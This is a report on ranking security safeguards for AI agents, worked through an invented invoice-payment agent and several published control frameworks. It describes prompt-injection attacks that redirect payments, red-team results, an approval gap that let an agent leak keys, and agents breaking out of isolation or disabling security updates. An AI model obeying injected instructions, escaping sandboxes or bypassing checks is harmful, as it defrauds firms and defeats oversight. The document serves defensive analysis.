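# Security Controls for Autonomous AI Agents, Ranked by Risk and Maturity

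## How an AI agent acts and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a computer program that runs a large language model in a loop with software tools. The model itself only produces text, which a person can read and ignore. The agent uses that text to operate tools that can send email, run code, change records or spend money, often without anyone checking each step first.

Organisations that deploy agents therefore have to choose which safeguards to require. The main candidates are scoped tool access (limits on the tools an agent can reach), execution gates (automatic checks before an action runs), human approval of specific actions, kill switches (ways to stop the agent from outside) and policy languages for delegation (formal rules for the authority one agent hands to another). All of them depend on the model proposing an action and ordinary software performing it.

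### The agent loop

In an invented example, an agent pays a firm's invoices. It reads emails from suppliers, matches each invoice to a purchase order (the firm's record of what it ordered and at what price) and pays from a company account. A sub-agent (a second model with its own instructions) reads the attachments and returns the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details. The agent handles 200 invoices a day on 250 working days, or 50,000 a year.

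Each invoice takes the agent several times around the same loop:

1. The runtime gathers the instructions: standing rules from the firm's developers, the task, and a list of tools with the parameters each one takes. The runtime is the ordinary software around the model. Engineers also call it the harness.
2. The runtime joins all this into a single text, the context, and sends it to the model.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given parameters, for example a payment function with an account number and an amount of $4,200.
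4. The runtime reads the tool call and runs the function.
5. The runtime adds the result to the context, whether that is the text of an email or a receipt from the bank, and queries the model again.

The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new query repeats the earlier context and adds the latest results, so a sentence from a supplier's email normally stays in the model's context for the rest of the task.

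The agent affects the outside world only when the function runs. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". It receives a description of each tool and, later, the result, but never the tool's code. When the invoice agent "pays" a supplier, the model writes a short piece of text containing an account number and an amount, and a conventional program with access to the bank account makes the transfer. That program can also block or delay the transfer. Many current products, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, already check actions at this point, according to *Cordon* (2026).

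However, a firm can only put checks in software it controls, and it does not always control the software that runs a tool. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the operation is usually complete before the customer's program receives any record of the model's request. Similarly, Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what code can reach) covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. The invoice agent's payment function would presumably be the firm's own, so the firm could check it, but it may not be able to check a currency lookup from an outside vendor.

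### Three sources of harm

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) lists ten risks of agents, but three broader categories are enough to follow a payment. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) distinguishes failures of the agent itself, manipulation by outsiders, and malfunctions of a tool or resource.

The invoice agent can fail without an attacker. It may read $1,450 as $14,500 or match an invoice to the wrong order, and at 50,000 invoices a year, an error rate of one in 10,000 still means five wrong payments. It may also pursue a goal that nobody intended. If its instructions stress clearing the day's queue, it may do so by paying invoices that have no purchase order. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK gives the similar example of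 an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case in which agents under test broke out of their isolation and into another company's systems without any human directing them to.

Outsiders can manipulate an agent through what it reads. Anyone who can email the firm an invoice can send text that the model will read, including instructions.

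The third possibility is a faulty or compromised tool. The purchase-order database may return an old price, or an intruder may have altered the database, and then a sensible tool call still produces a bad payment. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar case, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, uses it to gain the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's identity. Most defences for general-purpose agents would miss this attack because, according to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), they assume the tools are trustworthy and protect only the way the agent constructs its calls.

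All three can end in the same transfer to the same wrong account, which is why it makes sense to check the transfer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies the same security requirements whether a prohibited action comes from manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective. If the runtime compares each payee with the firm's register of suppliers, it stops a payment to an unknown account without anyone having to work out the cause first. (The register itself has to be sound, of course.)

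### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *A2AS* (2025) gives the example of a normal-looking invoice whose hidden text makes a financial assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The attacker needs no password or access to the firm's systems. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) calls this kind of attacker a malicious content provider, someone who may never use the agent.

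Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database can never treat a form entry as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such fix. The model receives the developer's instructions and the supplier's email as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

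David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party gets to act on its behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* took the idea from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics in it, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no right to touch the billing file asked the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name. The compiler overwrote the bills because it had no way to separate the user's authority from its own. Hardy's remedy was to make the program specify which permission it was using for each file it wrote. Programmers can do this with a compiler, but according to David C no equivalent repair exists inside a language model,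 so designers have to reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it can move the firm's money and a supplier cannot. The closest published test is in *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which ran automated attack tools against ten real open-source agent applications, including a banking assistant that pays bills. In one run, an attack tool added a note to an invoice from a legitimate vendor. The assistant retrieved the invoice, chose the attacker's name as the payee and filled in a payment method. It then asked the user to confirm, and the test ended there with no money moved. In a worse case, an agent in a group chat obtained management-only figures from a private agent and posted them to a member who had no right to see them. A sub-agent that reads attachments creates the same kind of link between two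 agents.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer showed no sign of it. Participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information, so the paper treats the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

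Those are rates per attempt, but an attacker can try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker who could revise the text up to 64 times. The fixed injections worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With revisions, the rate rose to 31% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. When the attacker wanted to change something, as a payment does, the rates were lower for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, at 8% and 29%. A dishonest supplier would get far less feedback than this attacker, since he would learn only whether the money arrived. Even so, the low rates for fixed injections are weak evidence of safety for a firm that accepts email from anyone.

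### Influencing the model and binding the runtime

Developers can respond by influencing the model, which they can do by writing firmer instructions, training it to rank the user's instructions above text in documents, or filtering suspicious content out of what it reads. They can also restrict the runtime so that it blocks certain actions regardless of what the model outputs.

Influence makes a bad tool call less likely, but it doesn't stop one the model has already produced. According to *NOMOS* (2026), defences of this kind don't change the executing software, so the tool still runs whatever the model finally calls. David C adds that a list of forbidden phrases will always miss some attacks, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A model may also make the call even when it detects the deception. In one fully logged test for *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not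 a Trust Boundary* (2026), 25 of 509 executed calls came in a response that also described the claim behind the request as forged. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not make the call once they had flagged the forgery.

The five safeguards can all bind the runtime, at different points on the loop:

- Scoped tool access acts before the first query, when the runtime fixes which tools, accounts and data the agent can reach at all.
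- An execution gate acts between the tool call and the function, where it allows, blocks or holds each proposed action.
- Human approval acts at that same point, on the calls that the runtime holds until a person has decided.
- A kill switch acts from outside the loop at any moment, by stopping the runtime and withdrawing its power to act.
- A policy language for delegation acts where the invoice agent hands work to its sub-agent, and sets down in a form that software can enforce how much authority goes along.

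Each of these also has a weaker version, written as a sentence in the model's instructions. "Always ask before paying" looks like human approval, but it only influences the model. The banking assistant that Zhou and colleagues tested stopped to ask for confirmation because its instructions required it to. The attacker's note in that run did not address the requirement, and one that did might have got further. If the payment function itself had required the user's confirmation to run, the wording of the note would not have mattered.

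The model still needs attention. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, firmer instructions were the most effective single defence, although their effect on the agents' usefulness varied by model. More capable models were not reliably more robust, so a firm cannot count on the next release to solve the problem.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares model-side guardrails with a monitor outside the model that applies task-specific rules, partly by simulating sustained attacks. In the simulation, a persistent attacker eventually succeeded every time against every combination of guardrails. No severe actions got past the monitor, although some less harmful ones did. The guardrail result depends heavily on the assumption that guardrails weaken under repeated attempts. The monitor result is more informative, because a fixed rule blocks the same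 call however the model came to produce it.

Constraining the runtime works only if the check covers every route to an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not for one harmless-looking network command. An injected instruction could use that command to leak secret keys. A check on tool calls can read details such as the payee and amount of a payment, but it covers only what passes through the tool interface. *Kairos* (2026) puts its check at the isolation boundary, where the agent's process meets the rest of the computer. A check there covers everything that crosses the boundary but has to reconstruct what each action means, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

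Some harm passes every check of this kind. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of a research paper containing text that biases a reviewing agent towards a favourable verdict without causing any unauthorised tool call. Similarly, a genuine supplier could pad a bill and add a plausible explanation that the invoice agent's model accepts. If the padded amount were within the purchase order's limit, the payment would go to the right account for a permitted sum, so no runtime rule would stop it.

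## What mandatory, recommended and advanced mean

A firm must have all mandatory safeguards in place before it runs an agent. It should normally adopt recommended safeguards, though it may adapt them or use something equivalent. Advanced safeguards are worth considering when the stakes are high or the likely attackers are skilled. These definitions are close to the three levels that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses for its agent controls.

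Other organisations use similar words and numbers for different things. GovTech uses "level 1" for the middle rank of control, but in a standard from OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, it is the minimum for every AI system. In a third scheme, TrustX, "tier 1" means the least risky kind of agent. A buyer who asks for "level 1 controls" could therefore get different safeguards depending on which scheme the supplier uses. Between them, the published schemes rank four things: how essential a safeguard is, how much assurance a deployment needs, how risky a system is, and how capable an organisation is.

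### How indispensable the safeguard is

GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems* ranks "cardinal" controls highest, at level 0. Teams must adopt these as written and cannot waive them. Level 1 is for standard controls, which teams may adapt "meaningfully and sensibly". Level 2 is for best practices, which are good to consider, especially for high-risk systems.

The controls belong to a register of 46 risks, which is based on a framework designed by Khoo and colleagues. They start with what an agent can do, such as carry out business transactions, execute code or search the internet. They then work out how each ability could fail and what harm would follow, and attach controls that make the failure less likely or less damaging. Paying a supplier is a business transaction, so the invoice agent needs the controls for that ability. If it cannot search the web, it does not need the web search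 controls, even the cardinal ones. One of these cardinal controls requires agents to search through a structured interface instead of scraping web pages, because a scraped page can carry an attacker's text into the model.

So "cannot be waived" applies only if the firm's agent has the ability in question. A list of mandatory safeguards needs the same kind of condition. For example, human approval of payments can be mandatory for agents that make payments, but requiring it of an agent that only summarises invoices would be pointless.

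GovTech assigns each control a level based on how critical it is, but gives no formula, so a firm that disputes a level has little to check its own view against. The register also includes some risks with no known effective control, and the development team has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

Even a team that has adopted every cardinal control has to make that decision, because two abilities can together create a risk that neither creates alone. An agent that only reads suppliers' emails cannot lose the firm's money, and one that only pays from a clean internal list is hard for outsiders to manipulate, but the invoice agent both reads the emails and makes payments. GovTech also warns that staff can misconfigure a sound control. A mandatory tier is therefore a minimum, and a firm can meet all its requirements and still have an agent it shouldn't run.

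### How much assurance a deployment needs

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0 instead ranks requirements by the kind of system that needs them. It has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, from training data to monitoring, and OWASP intends each requirement to be specific enough to test. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, valuable targets and other systems likely to face sophisticated attacks.

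A firm chooses one target level for the whole system, and OWASP advises at least level 2 for most systems in production. The invoice agent decides where money goes, so it belongs at level 2 or above. Level 1 requirements apply to every system, and a firm that targets level 2 must meet all the level 2 requirements as well, so level 2 should not be read as "recommended".

A single safeguard can also appear at several levels, because the higher levels make it harder to defeat. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, an April 2026 draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, requires human approval of financial transfers at level 1. Level 2 adds that the approval screen must show the full recipient and amount, and that an approval must be valid only for that exact payment. A firm could therefore meet the level 1 requirement with a screen that cuts off half the account number. For a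 payment agent, the level 2 requirements are arguably part of what makes approval useful.

The draft is only a rough guide to the levels in the released standard. It refers to a chapter 14, while the release has 12 chapters, and individual requirements have different numbers. For example, requirement 9.4.3 covers audit logs that nobody can alter unnoticed in the draft, but in the release it covers replacing agents' credentials on a schedule, which was 9.4.4 in the draft, at level 3. The content may have changed too. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article for the assurance company LRQA, mentions kill switches among the subjects of the released chapter on agents, whereas the draft chapter has only a shutdown for groups of agents. OWASP advises people to give the version number whenever they cite a requirement. A firm that writes AISVS into a policy should also take the level from the release.

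AISVS is meant to supply detailed controls to accompany OWASP's better-known lists of risks. OWASP published one of these lists, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, its entries include abuse of identity and privilege, poisoning of an agent's memory, insecure communication between agents, failures that cascade from one agent to another, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the list's purpose as providing a shared language for the field, and each entry refers to related entries in OWASP's older list for language model applications. Because the Top 10 covers risks, a firm cannot use it to decide whether a kill switch is mandatory or advanced, but it can check which of its own safeguards addresses each of the ten entries.

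OWASP keeps adding to this material, and in September 2026 it announced a separate Agent Control Standard and a new edition of the list for language model applications (OWASP, 2026).

### How risky the system is

A third approach is to rank the agent first and let its rank determine the safeguards. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, do this with twelve scores. (GovTech's framework, Agentic Risk & Capability, has the same abbreviation but is unrelated.) An assessor gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 for each of twelve properties, among them its autonomy, its authority to act, the number of systems it can reach, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can undo its actions. The scores then determine the tier:

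- Tier 1, low risk, requires a score of 1 on every property. The controls include documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight.
- Tier 2, medium risk, applies when the highest score is 2. The controls include limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring.
- Tier 3, high risk, applies when any score is 3 or when the agent is fully autonomous. The controls include validation by a third party, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the deployment.

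The method also averages the scores, with a threshold of 1.5 meant to help separate low risk from medium, but under the published rules the average can never change the result. An agent that scores 1 on every property averages exactly 1, and any higher score has already moved it out of tier 1. In effect, the tier is the agent's worst score. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. That seems right for payments, since an agent's short memory does not reduce the loss from a fraudulent transfer.

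The drawback is that a single disputed score can change the whole set of controls. Under the rubric, any agent with full authority to execute transactions scores a 3, so the invoice agent should be in tier 3. But Liu and colleagues give a typical transaction agent, one that handles purchases and payments, a 1 for authority to act, even though they define a 1 as being able only to read or advise. The agent's scores total 15 and average 1.25, which puts it in tier 2.

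Other examples in the paper are also hard to reconcile. A decision-support system, which leaves the final decision to a person, is in tier 3 because it may handle regulated data, so it ranks above the agent that moves money. A coding tool that only suggests text as a programmer types belongs in tier 1 according to one table, but Liu and colleagues' own scores put it in tier 2. They call the profiles illustrative and acknowledge that scoring is subjective. If the framework's designers can give a payment agent a 1 for its authority to act, two assessors in the same firm could easily disagree about that score.

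One advantage of ranking the system is that it draws attention to the agent's design. Suppose the invoice agent only prepared payments, and an employee released them from the bank's own website. The agent's authority to act would fall from 3 to 2, and it would no longer need a connection to the bank. The firm would have reduced the risk without adding monitoring software. Splitting the work between several agents would not help in the same way, because a system of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member.

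The rubric gives a low autonomy score to an agent that needs a person's approval for every action, so a safeguard can lower the tier that determines which safeguards the agent needs. A firm that uses human approval to get into a lower tier has to treat that approval as mandatory. If someone later switches it off, the agent's original tier applies again.

### How capable the organisation is

A small company with one developer cannot operate all the controls of a large bank, so some schemes rank organisations. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, divides its general CIS Controls into Implementation Groups according to an organisation's resources and exposure to risk. CIS has since extended the Controls to agents with a companion guide. *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, CIS's summary of that guide, includes requirements such as strict lists of allowed tools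 and human approval for high-impact actions, but it does not assign them to groups.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a scale specifically for how organisations manage AI agents' identities. At the "initial" level, agents log in with shared keys, hold broad permissions and leave records that don't clearly distinguish their actions from those of staff. At the "emerging" level, each agent has its own role, and the logs separate its activity from that of people. At the "defined" level, the organisation manages agents' identities centrally.

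A scale like this shows which controls a firm could operate. A firm at AWS's initial level has no way to revoke an agent's access, so it may be able to stop the invoice agent's program but cannot withdraw the agent's power to pay. Anyone who had copied the agent's keys could still use them. The firm would not have a full kill switch, even if its policy document included one.

But limited capability is a poor reason to relax the mandatory tier. The supplier's forged invoice is just as dangerous to a firm with one developer, and perhaps more so, because fewer people would notice the loss. If a firm cannot operate a mandatory safeguard, it should limit what the agent can do until the safeguard is unnecessary. It could also buy the safeguard as a service, but would then depend on the provider's checks. Capability is a better guide to the order in which a firm adopts recommended and advanced safeguards.

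### Government guidance without tiers

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) recommends more than 100 practices but does not rank them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies issued it jointly, and they include the cyber security authorities of all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The practices are grouped under the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. Strict limits on privileges are listed in the same way as trust scores for agents and advice on compressing logs, so a firm with a small budget cannot tell from the guidance which to do first.

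Two passages come close to defining a mandatory tier. An appendix lists prerequisites for organisations that have not yet introduced agents, including least-privilege access for each role, credentials that expire when a job is complete, a sandboxed environment and regular tests of the incident response plan. The conclusion also describes strong governance, explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight as "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". These four terms are broad, though, and some of the many ways a firm could satisfy "human oversight" are weak.

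The agencies are much firmer about where to use agents. Organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and should also consider whether a simpler solution, or dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk. They give this advice because standards are immature, evaluations only partly reflect real conditions, and agents may behave unexpectedly.

The rest of the document recommends human approval for high-impact actions, and human approval plus agreement between several agents for high-stakes ones, even though agents limited to low-risk work, as advised here, would take no such actions. The agencies also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself, so human approval may be there to catch an agent that has gone beyond its task. On that reading, approval does not make a high-risk task acceptable.

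The invoice agent's task would not qualify as low-risk or non-sensitive, because the agent pays from a company account and handles suppliers' bank details. A firm that followed the guidance strictly would at most let the agent read and match invoices, and would leave payments to a person or conventional software. Many firms will find this too cautious, and the guidance notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The guidance is still a useful corrective to any ranking of safeguards, because such a ranking is based on the assumption that the firm will run the agent.

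The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually provide something more specific. It maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and is developing "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of technology. In an August concept paper, NIST (2025) proposed overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. DHInsights gives office assistants and coding assistants as examples of single-agent systems, and describes multi-agent systems as several agents that coordinate a complex workflow. The invoice agent and its sub-agent would presumably count as a multi-agent system.

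Neither overlay exists yet, so a firm cannot look up what NIST would require of an agent. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, both were still proposed use cases in October 2026, and only the overlay for predictive AI had reached an annotated outline. The project's main change that month was a new name, which NIST adopted to comply with an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

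### Where the schemes put the five safeguards

GovTech gives levels to fairly narrow controls, such as the one on web searches, so it has no single level for a safeguard as broad as scoped tool access. The other schemes compare as follows:

| Safeguard | AISVS *C9* draft | Liu and colleagues (TrustX) | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Center for Internet Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
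| Scoped tool access | Level 1 | Not named | Prerequisite | Required |
| Execution gates | Level 1 | Not named, though tier 2 has limits on behaviour | Recommended | Encouraged |
| Human approval | Level 1, with stronger forms at level 2 | Tier 1, in a basic form | Oversight a prerequisite, approval recommended for high-impact actions | Mandatory for high-impact actions |
| Kill switches | Spending and time limits at level 1, automatic cut-offs at level 2, shutdown of agent groups at level 3 | Tier 2 | Not named, but interruption recommended | Not named |
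| Policy languages for delegation | Checks on delegated authority at level 2, no language required | Not named | Expiry dates and records of delegation recommended, no language required | Not named |

A "Not named" entry is weak evidence that a safeguard is unimportant under that scheme. Liu and colleagues give only a few examples for each tier, and the CIS entries come from a summary of a longer guide.

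The schemes agree most about scoped tool access. The AISVS draft requires it at the lowest level, the six agencies want it in place before any agent is deployed, and CIS calls least privilege "absolutely non‑negotiable". This is unsurprising because security engineers have applied least privilege to ordinary software for decades, and even an agent that is not especially intelligent or malicious can misuse access it doesn't need.

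The schemes seem to disagree most about kill switches, but much of the difference comes from what each one ranks. TrustX first lists a kill switch in tier 2. A tier 1 agent gives a kill switch little to stop, because it scores 1 on everything, which means that it can only read or advise, a person has to approve its every action, and anyone can fully reverse what it does. Any agent that can make payments is in at least tier 2, even on the generous scores in the paper's own example. TrustX therefore supports a kill switch for the invoice agent as clearly as a scheme that requires one for every agent that can act.

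The term "kill switch" covers several mechanisms, which may not all belong in the same tier. In the AISVS draft, limits on an agent's time and spending are at level 1, automatic termination when it exceeds them is at level 2, and an organised shutdown of many agents at once is at level 3. A firm with one invoice agent needs the first two far more than the third. The six agencies recommend the ability to interrupt an agent during a task and rules that automatically restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, though they never use the term "kill switch".

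The frameworks' labels for human approval agree more than their requirements do. The basic oversight in TrustX's first tier may mean that a person approves each action, or only that someone watches the agent and can step in. The AISVS draft requires the runtime to block a financial transfer until it has received and verified an approval. This is much stronger than having someone watch, because the invoice agent could complete a transfer in seconds while its supervisor was looking at something else. GovTech mentions human oversight of high-stakes decisions among the organisational measures for the risk that remains after the technical controls, whereas the AISVS draft makes approval a technical control.

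The CIS summary encourages execution gates, a layer of fixed checks on every proposed action, but mentions them only for multi-agent systems. The AISVS draft requires such checks at level 1, even for a single agent. The AISVS position is more convincing, because one agent with access to a bank account can misdirect a payment on its own. CIS may have been addressing a different problem, that of agents trusting each other's output without checking it.

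No scheme in the table requires a policy language for delegation. The AISVS draft requires that when an agent acts for a user, software must check both the agent's own permissions and the authority the user gave it, and refuse the action if either is insufficient. A firm could write those checks in a formal language or in ordinary code. The draft does call for policies written as code at level 3, but only for spending limits and automatic cut-offs. The schemes therefore give some support for ranking delegation controls as recommended, but almost none for requiring a particular language.

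### Mandatory in a standard, a contract and the law

GovTech's cardinal controls and the baseline level of AISVS bind an organisation only if it, or someone with power over it, has adopted them. Liu and colleagues describe OWASP's guidelines and the main frameworks from NIST and the international standards body ISO as influential but largely voluntary. Governments wrote the six agencies' guidance, but it is not law either, and it carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice.

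A contract can make a voluntary requirement enforceable. OWASP suggests that buyers refer to specific AISVS requirements when they evaluate suppliers. If the firm bought its invoice agent from a vendor, the contract could require the runtime to block every transfer until an employee approves it. The vendor would then have to provide that safeguard even if no regulator required it. This works best with requirements that somebody can test, because a clause requiring "appropriate human oversight" would mostly lead to disputes about what "appropriate" means.

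Insurance can have a similar effect. According to AgentCertified, a website about agent certification, the AIUC-1 standard was the first to link an agent's audit results to the price of insurance, and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first policyholder under it in February 2026. A firm that lacked one of the standard's safeguards could presumably still run its agent, but it might pay more for insurance or be unable to get it.

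A European firm could pass such an audit, hold the certificate and the insurance, and still be in breach of the EU's AI Act. AgentCertified notes that AIUC-1 has an American legal background and leaves out several of the Act's requirements. These cover transparency, the design of human oversight, the obligations of organisations that deploy AI, and assessments of the effect on fundamental rights.

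The law also leaves gaps that a standard may fill. Liu and colleagues point out that the AI Act predates the widespread use of agents and that its binding obligations apply to high-risk systems. An agent that only pays a firm's suppliers may well fall outside that category, while one that decides who receives credit is more likely to fall inside it. Liu and colleagues also report that the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk in American banking explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, yet they later cite it as a reason to put customer-facing transaction agents in tier 2 or higher. The guidance may be a sensible model for a bank, but it does not legally require the bank's agent to have a kill switch.

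## Ranking safeguards by the risk they remove

The published schemes rank safeguards without estimating how much harm each one prevents. A firm with a payment agent can roughly estimate this itself to decide which safeguard to install first.

### Likelihood, impact, exposure and reversibility

Likelihood is the chance that an action goes wrong, and impact is the size of the harm when it does. Khoo and colleagues rate each on a five-point scale, likelihood from very rare to very likely and impact from minimal to catastrophic. A failure's ratings can depend on the setting. They note that an invented fact might be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in legal work.

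Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm. It grows with the number of actions an agent takes and the number of outsiders who can reach it. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should consider an agent's access to sensitive data and its links to external systems under the Singaporean framework. The invoice agent is heavily exposed because it makes 50,000 payments a year and reads email from anyone who has its address.

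Residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, is rarely zero. For example, a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how easily someone can undo them. A draft for a person to read is fully reversible, a message to a customer is hard to reverse, and a transfer of funds is irreversible. A trade that the firm can still cancel falls between these extremes.

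That middle class suggests a simple improvement to the invoice agent. If the agent scheduled each payment for the following day, staff would have a day to cancel it. The delay would reduce the firm's losses only if staff checked the payments, and would halve those losses if staff caught half of the bad payments in time.

Hsu and colleagues also conclude that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. This comparison is useful because people often judge agents mainly by how independently they work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which Conventus Law describes, lists the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy as risk factors, without ranking them.

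### Expected loss for the invoice agent

A simple formula combines most of these ideas:

expected yearly loss = number of actions × chance that one goes wrong × loss when it does

The number of actions represents exposure, the chance represents likelihood, and the loss represents impact. If the firm can recover part of the money, only the rest counts as the loss.

As an invented example, suppose the invoice agent makes 50,000 payments a year, attackers manipulate 1 in 10,000 of them, and each manipulated payment costs the firm up to $100,000. The firm then makes five manipulated payments a year and loses up to $500,000.

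The firm is considering two safeguards. One is a filter that scans incoming email and catches 90% of manipulation attempts. The other is a cap in the payment function that blocks any single payment over $2,000. An attacker who knows about the cap will ask for exactly $2,000.

| Safeguards | Bad payments a year | Loss on each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
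| Filter that catches 90% | 0.5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Cap of $2,000 | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Cap and 90% filter | 0.5 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Filter that catches 30% | 3.5 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Cap and 30% filter | 3.5 | $2,000 | $7,000 |

The cap does better than the filter even when the filter is working well. The filter would have to catch 98% of attempts to match it. If attackers learn to evade the filter and its catch rate drops to 30%, a firm that relies on the filter alone loses seven times as much as before, while a firm that relies only on the cap still loses $10,000.

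The value of a safeguard also depends on what the firm has already installed. On its own, the 90% filter prevents $450,000 of losses a year, but behind the cap it prevents only $9,000. If it cost $20,000 a year to run, it would be worth buying only for a firm without the cap. A firm should therefore recalculate the savings from the remaining safeguards after each one it adds, because estimates made for each safeguard in isolation will overstate the value of the later ones.

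### Repeated small thefts

The table assumes that the number of attacks stays the same, but a cap gives attackers a reason to submit more invoices. A thief who wants $100,000 can submit 50 invoices for $2,000 each. If all five attackers did this, the firm would make 250 bad payments and lose $500,000, the same as with no cap. The loss on each bad payment would fall by 98%, but the chance that a payment is bad would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200.

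The cap would still have made the theft slower and easier to notice. The weak filter would also be more useful against a thief who has to succeed 50 times. If it had an independent 30% chance of catching each invoice, a thief would get between two and three payments through, on average, before the first catch. The firm could then block that supplier, having lost less than $5,000. Assuming independence is optimistic, because wording that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again. A firm that caps single payments therefore also needs to limit the total over time.

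### The argument for limiting impact first

The case for ranking limits on impact above defences that lower likelihood has four premises:

1. No available defence reduces the chance of manipulation to zero.
2. The firm cannot reliably measure the chance that remains, because attackers change their methods in response to the defence.
3. The firm can decide for itself how much harm a single action can do, and can enforce that limit in software that works the same way whatever the model has read.
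4. When mistakes are costly, a firm should secure the reduction it can be sure of before it pays for one that it has to estimate.

If all four are true, the firm should install the cap before the filter.

The first premise follows from the lack of any complete fix for prompt injection. David C writes that the task may not be a good use for a language model if the remaining risk is intolerable. The tests of web-browsing agents described earlier support the second premise, because attackers who could revise their text did far better than those who could not.

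For the third premise, David C suggests assuming that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Under that assumption, the firm sets the maximum harm when it chooses the tools and their limits. IMDA accordingly advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and external connections at the planning stage. The premise fails if the agent can pay in a way that bypasses the cap.

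The fourth premise is a judgement about how to treat uncertainty, and a firm could reasonably reject it and minimise its average loss instead. In the example, the cap is the better choice under both approaches, but only because the thefts are large. If the average theft were $10,000, the firm would lose $50,000 a year with no safeguards, $10,000 with the cap and $5,000 with the 90% filter, so the filter would be better. The two safeguards result in equal losses when the average theft is $20,000. A firm that expects many modest thefts has a fair reason to start with the filter, provided it trusts the filter's catch rate.

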